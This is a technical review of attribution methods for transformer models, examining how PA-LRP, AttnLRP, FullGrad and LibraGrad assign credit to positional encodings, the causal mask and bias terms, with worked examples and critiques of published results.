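The paper measures the share of credit that goes to position in DeiT, a family of image classifiers that treat small square patches of a picture as tokens. Position vectors received 16.75% of the credit in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base, so a method that discarded them would lose a substantial amount. These percentages compare the total of a position-only map with that of a full map. If both maps contain only positive entries, as the method's last step prescribes, the percentages are shares of the positive credit and not of the logit. They would also change if one moved a constant vector from the position table to the patch embeddings, although every classification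 would stay the same.

The paper proves that PA-LRP satisfies conservation for rotary encodings. The proof assumes that standard LRP already conserves the total, so that all of the credit reaches the embeddings, and shows that the total stays the same when each layer diverts some credit to a positional entry. Under that assumption, PA-LRP redistributes credit rather than recovering credit that standard LRP lost. The assumption doesn't hold for AttnLRP, because the softmax absorbs credit, and PA-LRP loses credit in the same way because it uses the same rule.

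### The two-token example

*Revisiting LRP* also argues that existing rules explain a model badly when it relies on position. Its proof uses a single ALiBi attention head with two tokens. The query, key and value matrices are all zero, and the value step adds a bias $b$, so both tokens have the value $b$. Standard LRP gives both tokens zero credit, and the paper concludes that LRP has missed the influence of position.

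But the proof leaves out the softmax and uses the distances themselves as attention weights. It also gives the slope a positive sign, which makes distant tokens count more. The second token then has a weight of 1 for the token before it and 0 for itself, so its output is $b$. The first token can attend only to itself, at distance zero, so its output is 0. In a real attention head, the weights sum to one. The second token's scores of 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and its output is $0.73b+0.27b=b$. The first token's single weight is 1, so its output is also $b$. Because the output is $b$ whatever the tokens are and wherever they stand, zero is the right credit for both tokens. The bias causes the output, and the token map leaves it out.

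With the softmax in place, PA-LRP gives no credit to position either. Half of the output's credit goes to the values, where the bias absorbs it. The other half goes to the attention weights, as $0.73\,b/2$ and $0.27\,b/2$. Each amount equals the weight times the total $b/2$, so the softmax rule reduces both to zero.

A small change produces a head in which position matters. Suppose each token has its own value, 1 for the first and 3 for the second, and the penalty is 1 per step of distance. At the second position, the scores are −1 and 0, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and the output is 2.46. Without the penalty, the weights would be equal and the output would be 2, so the penalty raises the output by 0.46. AttnLRP assigns 0.13 and 1.10 to the tokens and has no entry for the penalty, because it lists only tokens. PA-LRP also assigns 0.20 to the distance, and the softmax absorbs the remaining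 1.03. The 0.20 has the right sign but understates the effect of removing the penalty.

### Shifting every position by 100

PA-LRP would then divide this 0.20 between the two tokens' positions, and nothing in the model's behavior determines how. ALiBi uses only the distance $i-j$. When a token at position 5 attends to a token at position 3, each unit of credit for the distance becomes 2.5 for position 5 and −1.5 for position 3. Adding 100 to every position number leaves all distances and the output unchanged, but the shares become 52.5 and −51.5.

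Before the last step of PA-LRP, the two shares add up to one. Afterwards only the positive share remains, so the same unit of credit counts as 2.5 in one case and 52.5 in the other. This can distort the map within a single text too. If tokens at positions 5 and 3 get the same credit for their distance as tokens at positions 105 and 103, the later pair adds 21 times as much to the map. A reader might conclude that order matters more toward the end of a long text. This doesn't affect the paper's results, because none of its experiments uses a model with ALiBi.

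Rotary encodings have the same symmetry, since a score depends only on the difference between two rotation angles. Suppose a query and a key are both $(1,0)$ before rotation, and the model rotates the query by 60 degrees and the key by zero. Their score is $\cos 60°=0.5$. If the credit for the score equals its value, the two rotations together receive 0.25, all of it positive. Rotating both vectors by another 60 degrees leaves the score at 0.5 and the rotations' total at 0.25, but that total is now the sum of 0.375 in positive entries and −0.125 in negative ones. PA-LRP would count 0.375, which is 50% more than before, while the credit for the content of the query and key does not change.

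When a model adds a position vector to each token embedding, shifting the text to different positions can change the output, because the model may have learned a different vector for every position. If the output changes, absolute position is one of its causes. How much credit position should get is still uncertain, because one can add a constant vector to every position vector and subtract it from every token embedding without changing their sums.

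### Distance as the unit of credit

For ALiBi, the remedy is to stop one step earlier and assign $R(P_{ij})$ to the distance between the two tokens, which is the same for positions 5 and 3 as for 105 and 103. With rotary encodings, the rotations of the query and the key combine into a single rotation that depends only on the distance, and this rotation could receive the credit that PA-LRP gives to the two separately. This makes the explanation longer, because every pair of tokens has an entry in every head. Adding up the entries for equal distances would shorten it again and could show, for example, that a head mostly uses the token immediately before the current one.

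The behavior of language models also suggests that exact position numbers matter little. In *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, Han and Ji (2025) note that language models can still understand texts with perturbed positions and, with recent techniques, can handle texts longer than any they saw in training. Perturbing positions usually changes some of the distances between tokens as well, so small differences in distance may also matter little.

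In a rotary model, the effect of a distance depends on the tokens it separates. *Deconstructing Positional Information* observes that earlier research mostly explained positional encodings by how influence fades with distance, and gave too little attention to how position interacts with meaning. An ALiBi head lowers every score by the same amount at a distance of two, but a rotation for that distance may raise the score of one query-key pair and lower that of another. Credit for distance in a rotary model therefore always applies to that distance between those particular tokens.

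Even when the credit goes to distance, which distance receives it depends on how the scores are written. Adding a constant to all of a softmax's scores leaves its weights unchanged, so the head with penalties of −1 and 0 would work identically with bonuses of 0 and 1. That change moves the 0.20 from the distance between the two tokens to the second token's distance from itself. The sum over all the tokens that a position attends to is 0.20 in both versions, so it is safer to credit the whole set of distances than any single one. This still omits the position information that the causal mask supplies.

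### Results on text and images

The preprint tests PA-LRP on text by ranking the tokens by credit and then giving the model only some of them. The generation test starts with an empty text and adds tokens back, those with the most credit first. The pruning test starts with the full text and removes tokens, those with the least credit first. In both tests, a good ranking keeps the model's output close to its output for the full text. AU-MSE accumulates the squared difference between the two outputs, so lower is better. AUAC tracks the model's score for the class in question, so higher is better.

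Three of the models were fine-tuned to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. A fourth, LLaMA 3-8B, was not fine-tuned, and it answered multiple-choice questions and predicted the next token of Wikipedia articles. The position-only variant ranks tokens by their positional credit alone. The table gives the AU-MSE.

| Model and task | Generation: AttnLRP | Generation: position only | Generation: PA-LRP | Pruning: AttnLRP | Pruning: position only | Pruning: PA-LRP |
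|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, reviews | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 | 6.548 | 6.823 | 6.325 |
| LLaMA 2-7B quantized, reviews | 11.348 | 10.730 | 10.137 | 10.067 | 10.774 | 9.685 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, reviews | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 | 4.030 | 3.947 | 4.082 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, questions | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 | 68.856 | 63.141 | 63.424 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next token | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 | 42.003 | 40.800 | 40.735 |

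PA-LRP has a lower error than AttnLRP in nine of the ten comparisons and the best AUAC in all ten, beating AttnLRP by 0.002 to 0.017. The gains are smallest for next-token prediction, and *Revisiting LRP* suggests that shifts in credit matter less to the prediction in long texts such as Wikipedia articles. The tables have no error bars, so the smallest differences are hard to judge.

For the generation test, the preprint reports that PA-LRP reduced the error by 14.5% on LLaMA 2-7B, 10.6% on its quantized copy (a version that stores its parameters less precisely) and 51.41% on Tiny-LLaMA. The Tiny-LLaMA figure matches the position-only variant, whose error is 3.918 against AttnLRP's 8.065. PA-LRP itself has an error of 4.915, a reduction of 39%. AttnLRP also has the lower error in the pruning test on Tiny-LLaMA, so the claim that PA-LRP does better on every measure is slightly off. On that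 model, AttnLRP's error is twice as high in the generation test as in the pruning test, while the position-only variant's barely changes. The largest gain in the table may therefore come more from one unusually poor baseline score than from giving credit to the positional encoding.

Much of PA-LRP's advantage depends on keeping only positive credit from each layer. The paper's ablation on LLaMA 2-7B and the film reviews let positive and negative positional credits from different layers offset each other. AUAC fell from 0.796 to 0.759 in the generation test and from 0.790 to 0.758 in the pruning test, below AttnLRP's 0.779 and 0.777. The ablated version beat AttnLRP only on generation error (7.124 against 7.629), and its pruning error was higher (7.158 against 6.548). On this dataset, positional entries helped consistently only when combined with the positive-only step, which gives up completeness.

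The paper compares the two methods on images using the three DeiT models. When the patches with the least credit were masked first, accuracy stayed higher with PA-LRP's ranking in all six comparisons, by an average of 3.97 points for the class the model predicted. Masking the patches with the most credit first should make accuracy drop quickly, and on this test PA-LRP did worse in three of the six comparisons. Two were on the Tiny model, where it scored 3.579 against 2.796 for the predicted class and 3.214 against 2.503 for the true class. The third was on the Base model, where it scored 9.237 against 8.032 for the true class.

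This pattern suggests that PA-LRP is better at finding patches that don't matter than at finding the few that matter most. PA-LRP scores better in all six cases, by 1.5 to 5.5 points, on the area between the two curves, the measure that Achtibat and colleagues prefer.

Another test turns each map into an outline of the object and compares it with a human-labeled outline. PA-LRP raised the overlap between the two (mean intersection over union) from 50.1 to 51.4 for the Base model, from 50.0 to 51.7 for Small and from 52.85 to 55.92 for Tiny. In the example images, positional credit covers most of a snake, a bird or a shark, while AttnLRP concentrates on a few patches such as a bird's beak. The paper treats that concentration as a weakness. But if the classifier recognizes birds by their beaks, a map that highlights the beak is more accurate than one that covers the whole bird, even if the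 second looks better. The paper also predicts that position matters more for objects in typical surroundings, such as boats on water, but does not test this.

### What masking can measure

All of these tests use the final map, which has one number per token. PA-LRP gets that number by adding the credit for the token's position to the credit for its embedding, so the test score doesn't depend on how the credit is split between the two. A token with 1.5 for its embedding and 0.6 for its position ranks the same as one with 2.1 for its embedding and nothing for its position. Swapping the embedding and position labels wouldn't change the score either. Masking removes a token's content but usually leaves its position in place, so the tests usually don't measure what happens when the positional information changes.

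A user who only wants to know which tokens a LLaMA model relied on can still expect a somewhat better ranking from PA-LRP than from AttnLRP, using a single backward pass. In the question-answering test, the position-only variant ranked tokens better than AttnLRP on all four measures, which shows that the credit PA-LRP labels as positional contains information about which tokens matter.

It is less clear whether that information concerns position. In a rotary model, the positional entry receives half of the credit that arrives at a token's query and key in each layer, whatever the angle of rotation. The position-only map therefore largely shows how much each token's queries and keys mattered, read layer by layer before positive and negative amounts can cancel on the way down to the embeddings. Such a map could beat AttnLRP even if order played no part in the prediction. Attribution methods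 can also favor certain positions regardless of the model, a bias that *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) sets out to measure. The paper that tests the position-only map against AttnLRP controls for neither possibility. One control would be to multiply the queries and keys by the identity matrix and give that matrix the same half share. If its credit ranked the tokens as well as the rotations' credit does, the gains would come from reading the credit layer by layer and not from position.

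## Position information that comes from the causal mask and the first token

A decoder can learn the order of its tokens without any positional encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same text, with different encodings or none (*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, 2022). Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 13.10 without an encoding, 13.05 with learned position vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi.

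The model without position vectors still used word order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled all the tokens before a randomly chosen one, the average loss on the chosen token rose from about 4 to 11. They also trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict each token's place in the text from its vector in the residual stream. After the first layer, the probe did no better than chance, but by the middle layers it did about as well as on the model with learned position vectors.

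Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask supplies the missing information, because each token can attend only to its predecessors and the model can in effect count them. A result from a model without a causal mask supports this. The model, which fills in blanks using the whole text, had a perplexity of 147.18 without a position encoding and about 4 with one. Rotary encoding doesn't give such models much information about absolute position. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), a probe explained 6% to 32% of the variance in position in a model with rotary encoding and no causal mask, and up to 99% in a version with added position vectors.

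### The softmax denominator

Suppose every attention score depends only on distance, so that position $i$ gives position $j$ the score $f(i-j)$. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, write the attention weight under a causal mask as

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{e^{f(0)}+e^{f(1)}+\dots+e^{f(i)}} .$$

The numerator of the attention weight depends only on distance, but the denominator has $i+1$ terms at position $i$, counting from zero, so the weight also depends on $i$. If all scores are equal, each visible token gets a weight of 1/2 at position 1, 1/3 at position 2 and 1/4 at position 3. The token immediately before the current one has a different weight at each position, even though its score is the same.

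This effect weakens at later positions. With equal scores, the weight drops by 1/6 between positions 1 and 2, but only by about a millionth between positions 999 and 1,000. The effect weakens faster if scores fall with distance. With an ALiBi penalty of 1 per step and no other differences in score, a token's weight on itself is 1 at position 0, then 0.73, 0.67 and 0.64, and it never drops below 0.63.

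### From attention weights to a position signal

Attention weights that differ between positions are not enough to reveal a token's position. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* that attention weights always sum to one, so if all the tokens in a text are identical, every position receives the same weighted average, however the weights are distributed.

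A distinct first token solves this problem. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) constructs a head that scores all tokens equally and reads 1 from the BOS token and 0 from every other token. Its output at position $i$ is $1/(i+1)$, which a feed-forward block can convert into the position number. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) notes that this signal is weaker than the one from added position vectors.

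Ordinary differences between tokens can also be enough to reveal position. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, fed random vectors to an untrained decoder without a position encoding. Its heads averaged almost evenly over the visible tokens, and an average of many independent vectors varies less than an average of a few. The variance of the attention output was therefore inversely proportional to the number of visible tokens, and a probe could recover position from the untrained model. Without a mask, the variance would be the same at every position. After training, the lowest layer still showed this pattern, but higher layers departed from it.

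The residual stream carries these signals into later queries and keys, so the attention scores no longer depend only on distance. In *Behind RoPE*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved this for the second layer of a simplified decoder with no learned parameters. They also averaged the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B over 1,000 texts and subtracted the mean for each distance. From the second layer on, differences of up to about 1 remained, compared with a typical score range of −10 to 10 in these models.

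### The activation at position 0

Position 0 can attend only to itself. A softmax over one score returns 1 whatever the score is, so a rotary encoding has no effect there. In the simplified form that Ruscio and colleagues use, which leaves out normalization, each layer computes

$$x_0^{(\ell+1)}=\text{FFN}_\ell\big(x_0^{(\ell)}+x_0^{(\ell)}W_{OV}^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where $x_0^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at position 0 in layer $\ell$, and FFN is the feed-forward block. No other token appears on the right-hand side. In a model that always starts with a BOS token, position 0 therefore has the same activations for every text.

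Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this on eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the vector at position 0 did not vary. The mask guarantees this result, so the test mainly checks the software. The vector's length is more informative, growing in Llama from 1.13 at the embedding to about 594 by layer 5. In both models, the vector is about 14 times as long as a typical vector at later positions.

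Later heads can use this fixed vector to infer position, just as the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues uses the BOS token, because the vector's share of an average falls as more tokens become visible. Qwen-2.5-3B adds no BOS token, so its first vector changes with the first token of the text. Ruscio and colleagues gave the model 300 prompts that differed only in that token. For two heads in layer 5, the token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction of their output at a later position.

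The special state of position 0 seems to come from attending to only one vector. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced position 16 to attend only to itself, and extremely large activations appeared there in all five models they tested, though the effect was weaker in Mistral. In Llama-3.2-3B, a text made of one repeated token produced such activations at every position. This agrees with the proof by Luo and colleagues, because averaging identical vectors gives the same result as attending to just one.

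### Measuring absolute position in attention

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much of a head's attention scores absolute position explains once distance has explained all it can. Their baseline fits one free value for each distance, so it can match any pattern that depends on distance alone. A second fit adds $i$ and $j$ as linear terms. The leakage is the increase in the share of variance explained:

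$$\Delta R^2=R^2_{\text{full}}-R^2_{\text{base}} .$$

The added terms are linear, so the measure misses nonlinear effects of position unless a straight line approximates them. The test texts were 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. Ruscio and colleagues then removed the causal mask from the trained models and measured the leakage again. They attribute the leakage that disappears to the mask and the rest to the residual stream.

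| Measurement | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, whole text | 0.0143 | 0.0153 | 0.0182 |
| Leakage, whole text, no mask | 0.0051 | 0.0014 | 0.0022 |
| Leakage, positions 0 to 4 | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| Leakage, positions 0 to 4, no mask | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.161 |
| Mask's share, whole text | 64% | 91% | 88% |
| Mask's share, positions 0 to 4 | 62% | 80% | 49% |
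| Mask's share, average over layers | 38% | 79% | 34% |

Over a whole text, absolute position explains less than 2% of the variance in an average head. The leakage is concentrated in the first 25 tokens. In Llama, it is 0.296 at positions 0–4, 0.080 at positions 5–11, 0.032 at positions 12–24, and at most 0.016 after that. Between positions 5 and 49, removing the causal mask makes little difference in Llama and Mistral but cuts Qwen's leakage by more than three quarters.

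The mask's share in Mistral is 88%, 49% or 34%, depending on the calculation. The layer averages can't come from the same fit as the whole-text figures, because at least about half of the leakage survives in every Mistral layer and the total for all layers therefore could not fall to 12%. Adding up the separate measurements for seven ranges of positions gives 39% for Llama, 80% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, so the layer averages probably come from those measurements, which give much more weight to the first few tokens.

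Ruscio and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their variants of rotary encoding and to sliding-window attention, which limits how far back a token can attend. Sliding-window attention is a doubtful explanation for Mistral, because the original Mistral 7B had a window of 4,096 tokens, far longer than the passages, and later versions dropped the window. Qwen is the only one of the three models without a BOS token, which may be why its residual stream contributes so little.

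The contributions of the causal mask and the first token may not add up. Ruscio and colleagues call additivity an approximation, because a model without its mask computes different activations from the same text. More specifically, without the mask, position 0 attends to every token and loses its fixed activations. Removing the mask therefore disturbs both sources, and some of the leakage that disappears may have come from the first token.

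Removing the mask doesn't make the denominator constant either. The denominator then has the same number of terms at every position, but the first and last positions have neighbors on only one side. With a penalty of 1 per step in both directions, a token's weight on itself is about 0.63 at either end of a long text and 0.46 in the middle.

It is also unclear which quantity the fits describe. Ruscio and colleagues say they fit the scores, which are computed before dividing by the softmax denominator. In the first layer of a rotary model, the scores depend only on token embeddings and distance, so removing the mask cannot change them. Yet removing it eliminates about half of the leakage in Mistral's first layer. This would make sense if they fitted the logarithms of the attention weights, which include the denominator.

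After removing the mask, Ruscio and colleagues tested the first token's contribution by replacing the BOS embedding in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random token. Leakage at positions 0 to 4 fell by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. This drop is about a sixth of the leakage with the mask in place. Replacing the vector at position 0 with an average from the middle of the same text reduced leakage by 22% when done only in layer 11, but raised it by 28% when done in every layer. They attribute the increase to putting a vector that varies between texts where the model normally has a constant one.

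The leakage could not be traced to a small part of the network. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the direction in the residual stream that best predicts position reduced leakage by 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that read most from the first token reduced it by 8%, while switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%.

### Credit for the mask

An attribution that credits only the positional encoding misses the position information that comes from the causal mask. The clearest case is a model that Haviv and colleagues trained without a positional encoding. PA-LRP would have no positional entry for this model, even though shuffling the preceding tokens nearly triples its loss.

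The mask determines which terms enter a sum and has no activation, so it is hard to add to such a method. Software usually implements it by adding 0 to the scores of visible tokens and negative infinity to the others. The epsilon rule assigns no credit to the zeros, and the hidden tokens get none because their attention weight is zero.

Attribution methods credit this position information to tokens instead of the mask. In the head that Kazemnejad and colleagues construct, the output at position 3 is 1/4 because four tokens are visible. With frozen attention, the BOS token receives the whole 1/4 and the other three tokens receive nothing, even though the BOS token is the same in every text. Replacing one of the other tokens with another word doesn't change the output, so that token's credit is zero. Deleting it raises the output to 1/3, so its credit is −1/12. Only deleting a token or masking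 attention to it shows that the number of tokens matters.

One could give that number its own entry. With only the BOS token visible, the head's output would be 1, so the output of 1/4 splits into 1 for the BOS token and −3/4 for the three additional tokens. If the reference is a two-token text instead, the entries are 1/2 and −1/4. Credit for tokens depends on the baseline in the same way.

Comparing the model with and without its mask still requires this choice. The mask hides nothing from the last position, where the model predicts the next token. In a one-layer model, removing the mask would leave that prediction unchanged, so the comparison would attribute none of it to the mask, even though the attention weights still depend on how many tokens came before. In deeper models, the comparison measures only the mask's effect at earlier positions.

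### Positional importance layer by layer

Another approach is to measure how much each place in a text matters, whichever words occupy it. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, moved a window of ten words through a text one word at a time, so that each word they counted appeared once in every place. For each window they computed layer conductance, a form of integrated gradients that measures how much of the effect on the output passes through a given hidden state:

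$$C_\ell(s)=\sum_{d}\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}\,\frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $h_{\ell,s,d}$ is entry $d$ of the hidden state at position $s$ in layer $\ell$, $f$ is the logit of the next token, and $\alpha$ moves the input from a baseline of zero embeddings to the actual text. Rescaling the scores in each window to sum to one and averaging them over all words gives a profile of ten numbers for each layer.

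Rahimi and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. The profiles for eight texts and a scrambled version of one of them had correlations above 0.99. In early layers, the last two positions received 30% to 40% of the importance, compared with 20% if all positions counted equally. This share grew with depth until the last word received almost all the importance. The first two positions received more than 25% in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, but little in Phi-2.

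The design separates position from word identity, because the same words appear at every position. The high correlations are weaker evidence, since two profiles with the same large peak at the end can correlate strongly even if they differ elsewhere. The growth of that peak doesn't show that early words lose influence, because attention has already copied information from them into later positions, and after the last layer only the final position can affect the next-token logit.

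The profiles cannot show what causes the preference for certain positions. Each position gets a single number, which combines the effects of the encoding, the mask and the residual connections. Absolute position and distance from the end also change together when the window length is fixed. In a ten-word window, for example, the first word is always nine words before the last. A run with 50-word windows gave similar profiles with a deeper dip in the middle, but any fixed length has the same problem.

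Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) separate these contributions in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* by modeling how information flows through the layers. They mix each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, and multiply the results across layers. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the causal mask shifts influence toward early tokens, while residual connections and position encodings that favor nearby tokens shift it toward recent ones.

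The first two effects appear in an example with three tokens, two layers and equal attention scores. With attention alone, the first, second and third tokens have 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 of the influence on the last position, even though each layer weights all visible tokens equally. If half of each layer's output comes from the residual connection, the shares become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. The middle token now has the least influence, without any training or positional encoding. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the same U shape for untrained decoders of any depth.

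Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predicted profiles with measured token influence across 30 combinations of models and datasets. The average distance between the two fell from 0.62, for a model with attention alone, to 0.09 when they estimated the strength of the residual connection in each layer. These are averages over many texts, so they can show that the first token tends to receive more credit because of its position, but not how much of its credit in a single prediction is due to position.

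## Bias terms and other constants

In the linear layer $3x_1+x_2+2$ from the first example, the bias adds 2 to the output for every text. In a deep network, most biases pass through further layers before they reach the logit, and their effect on it depends on the text.

### The FullGrad identity

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, derived an exact account of biases for networks of ReLU units. The derivation starts with a network that has no biases. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, and the same is true of a linear layer without a bias. For the whole network, $f(kx)=k\,f(x)$ for any positive $k$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k=1$ gives

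$$\nabla_x f(x)\cdot x=f(x),$$

so gradient times input is complete for these networks. Biases break the proof, because they stay the same when the input doubles. But if one multiplies the biases by $k$ as well, the output again grows by a factor of $k$, and the same step gives

$$f(x;b)=\nabla_x f\cdot x+\nabla_b f\cdot b .$$

In the FullGrad identity, each bias has its own entry, equal to the bias's value times the gradient of the output with respect to that bias.

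Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate it with $f(x)=a-\text{ReLU}(b-x)$, where both biases equal 1. At $x=2$ the unit is off, the output is 1, and the outer bias $a$ gets all the credit. At $x=0.5$ the unit is on, and the output of 0.5 is the sum of 0.5 for the input, 1 for $a$ and −1 for the inner bias $b$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would instead give the input all the credit at $x=2$, since the output at zero is 0. They prefer to credit the parameters because the result then doesn't depend on a choice of baseline.

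They also prove that a map with one number per input cannot replace the longer list. A linear function of $D$ inputs has $D+1$ parameters, counting its bias, but the map has only $D$ numbers. If the map depends only on the linear function that applies near the input, two different functions must sometimes produce the same map, and it is then impossible to recover both outputs from it.

In a multilayer network, the gradient for each bias is a product of the weights in later layers. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) writes out this product, with a mask after each layer that zeroes inactive units. The input affects a bias's contribution only by setting these masks.

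FullGrad is also the name of a heatmap for image classifiers that adds the credits of biases to those of pixels. In a convolutional network the same bias acts at every location in the picture, so its credit at each location can be drawn there. To make the heatmap clear, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values, rescale each layer's map and leave out the biases of fully connected layers, so the heatmap is no longer complete. In their 2019 tests on the image network VGG-16, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad scored lowest changed the output less than blacking out those that the other maps scored lowest. That result is now mainly of historical interest. In a 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues wrote that it was still unknown how to adapt FullGrad to text.

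A transformer applies the same biases at every token position, so a visualization could similarly show their credit across the text. But readers would mistake the credit shown on a word for credit to the word itself.

### Curved functions and implicit biases

The identity needs every operation to be linear or to consist of straight pieces, like a ReLU. Most operations in a transformer are curved. For a curved activation $\sigma$, Srinivas and Fleuret take the tangent at the actual value $z$:

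$$\sigma(z)=\sigma'(z)\,z+b_\sigma .$$

The remainder $b_\sigma$ is an implicit bias, the part of an operation's output that gradient times input does not account for. It is zero for a ReLU. The table gives the remainder for some common operations. GELU, the activation in GPT-2 and BERT, multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| Operation | Output | Gradient times input | Implicit bias |
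|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GELU at 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 | −0.24 |
| Product of 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| First softmax weight for scores 1.10 and 0 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| An entry $v$ of a normalized vector | $v$ | 0 | $v$ |

Normalization is the extreme case because doubling a vector doesn't change its normalized version. The gradient along the vector is therefore zero, and the implicit bias is the entire output. (This is very slightly inexact because software adds a small constant to the divisor.) BERT normalizes the sum of each token's word, position and segment embeddings before the first block, so gradient times input, computed on that sum, gives every token a total credit of practically zero, whatever the model predicts.

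With implicit biases included, the identity holds by definition for any differentiable network, because an implicit bias is whatever remains after subtracting the gradient term. Unlike real biases, implicit biases are not parameters, and they change with the text. An implicit bias of 0.54 for a softmax weight shows only that the weight exceeds the gradient term by 0.54.

### LibraGrad

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, get rid of the remainders instead of listing them. They leave the forward pass alone and change how gradients flow backward through four kinds of operation in vision transformers such as DeiT:

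- In attention, gradients pass only through the values. The attention weights count as constants.
- GELU and similar activations multiply their input by a gate. The gate counts as a constant, so an input of 1 to GELU gets a credit of 0.84.
- Some feed-forward blocks multiply two branches together. Each branch keeps half of its gradient, which corrects the double counting in the table's product.
- In normalization, the divisor counts as a constant, while gradients still pass through the subtraction of the mean.

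With these changes, the credits assigned to the inputs and the real biases add up to the output exactly. Mehri and colleagues measured the gap between the output and the total credit on 100 images. It averaged 11.0 for ordinary FullGrad across seven models and 0.0 with LibraGrad. AttnLRP averaged 13.6, though this measure treats credit absorbed by biases as missing.

The 0.0 follows from the algebra, so getting it mostly confirms that the code is right, and Mehri and colleagues call the test a sanity check. Completeness also has a drawback, because three of the four changes freeze something that the input helped to determine. For example, the attribution omits a patch's influence on the attention weights.

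Another experiment by Mehri and colleagues suggests that biases hardly matter for ranking patches. They hid the patches with the highest credit first and scored how much accuracy the model lost, so a higher score means a better ranking. On the model EVA2-S, the full method scored 71.7, compared with 71.5 without the bias terms and 49.9 without the change to normalization. They conclude that software can leave out the biases without severe consequences.

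However, this experiment used a variant called FullGrad+, which adds up credits for the hidden vectors at every layer. Those vectors already contain what earlier biases added, so leaving out the separate bias terms removes only part of the biases' influence on the map. FullGrad+ also counts the same amounts once per layer, so it is not the version whose gap was zero.

### One unit under four treatments

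A single ReLU unit is enough to compare the ways of handling a bias. Suppose two tokens feed the unit and its bias is 0.4. In text A, the tokens contribute 0.6 and −0.2, so the output is 0.8. In text B, they contribute −0.2 and −0.1, so the output is 0.1. In text C, they contribute −0.6 and −0.2, so the sum is negative even with the bias, and the unit is off.

| Treatment | Text A (output 0.8) | Text B (output 0.1) | Text C (output 0) |
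|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entry | 0.6, −0.2, bias 0.4 | −0.2, −0.1, bias 0.4 | 0, 0, bias 0 |
| Absorption | 0.6, −0.2 | −0.2, −0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Equal spreading | 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Proportional spreading | 1.2, −0.4 | 0.07, 0.03 | 0, 0 |

Absorption, the usual treatment in relevance propagation, gives the tokens the same credits as listing the bias separately, but the reader doesn't see the bias. This is confusing in text B, where the output is positive and both visible credits are negative.

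Proportional spreading, which Achtibat and colleagues call omitting the bias, gives the worst result in text B. Both tokens pushed the unit down and only the bias kept it on, yet both tokens get positive credit. The signs flip because the method divides each token's negative contribution by the negative sum of both. Equal spreading avoids the flip, but it gives the first token no credit, even though that token pushed the unit down more than the second.

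In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) built bias back-propagation, a spreading method for whole networks. It starts at the output layer, assigns that layer's bias to the layer's inputs, combines the result with the bias of the layer before, and repeats until it reaches the input. They present the resulting map as a complement to the usual gradient map. Keeping the two maps separate lets a user see how much of the credit came from biases.

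Comparing two texts gives a reason to credit tokens with part of a bias. Texts A and C differ only in the first token's contribution, so that token accounts for the whole difference between the output of 0.8 in text A and 0 in text C, including the 0.4 that a separate entry assigns to the bias. Explaining this difference from a reference is a separate question from what the output is made of. Spreading mixes the two questions, since it uses no reference text and divides the bias by a fixed rule.

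### Networks built without biases

Training a network without biases also avoids the problem. Hesse and colleagues showed that in such networks gradient times input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Since $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$, the gradient is the same at every point on the straight line from zero to $x$, so its average along the line equals the gradient at $x$.

Their proof covers the wider class of functions for which $f(\alpha x)=\alpha^k f(x)$ with $k$ at least 1. For these functions, integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by $k$. The product $x_1x_2$ has $k=2$, which explains why gradient times input gives each factor 1 and integrated gradients gives each ½.

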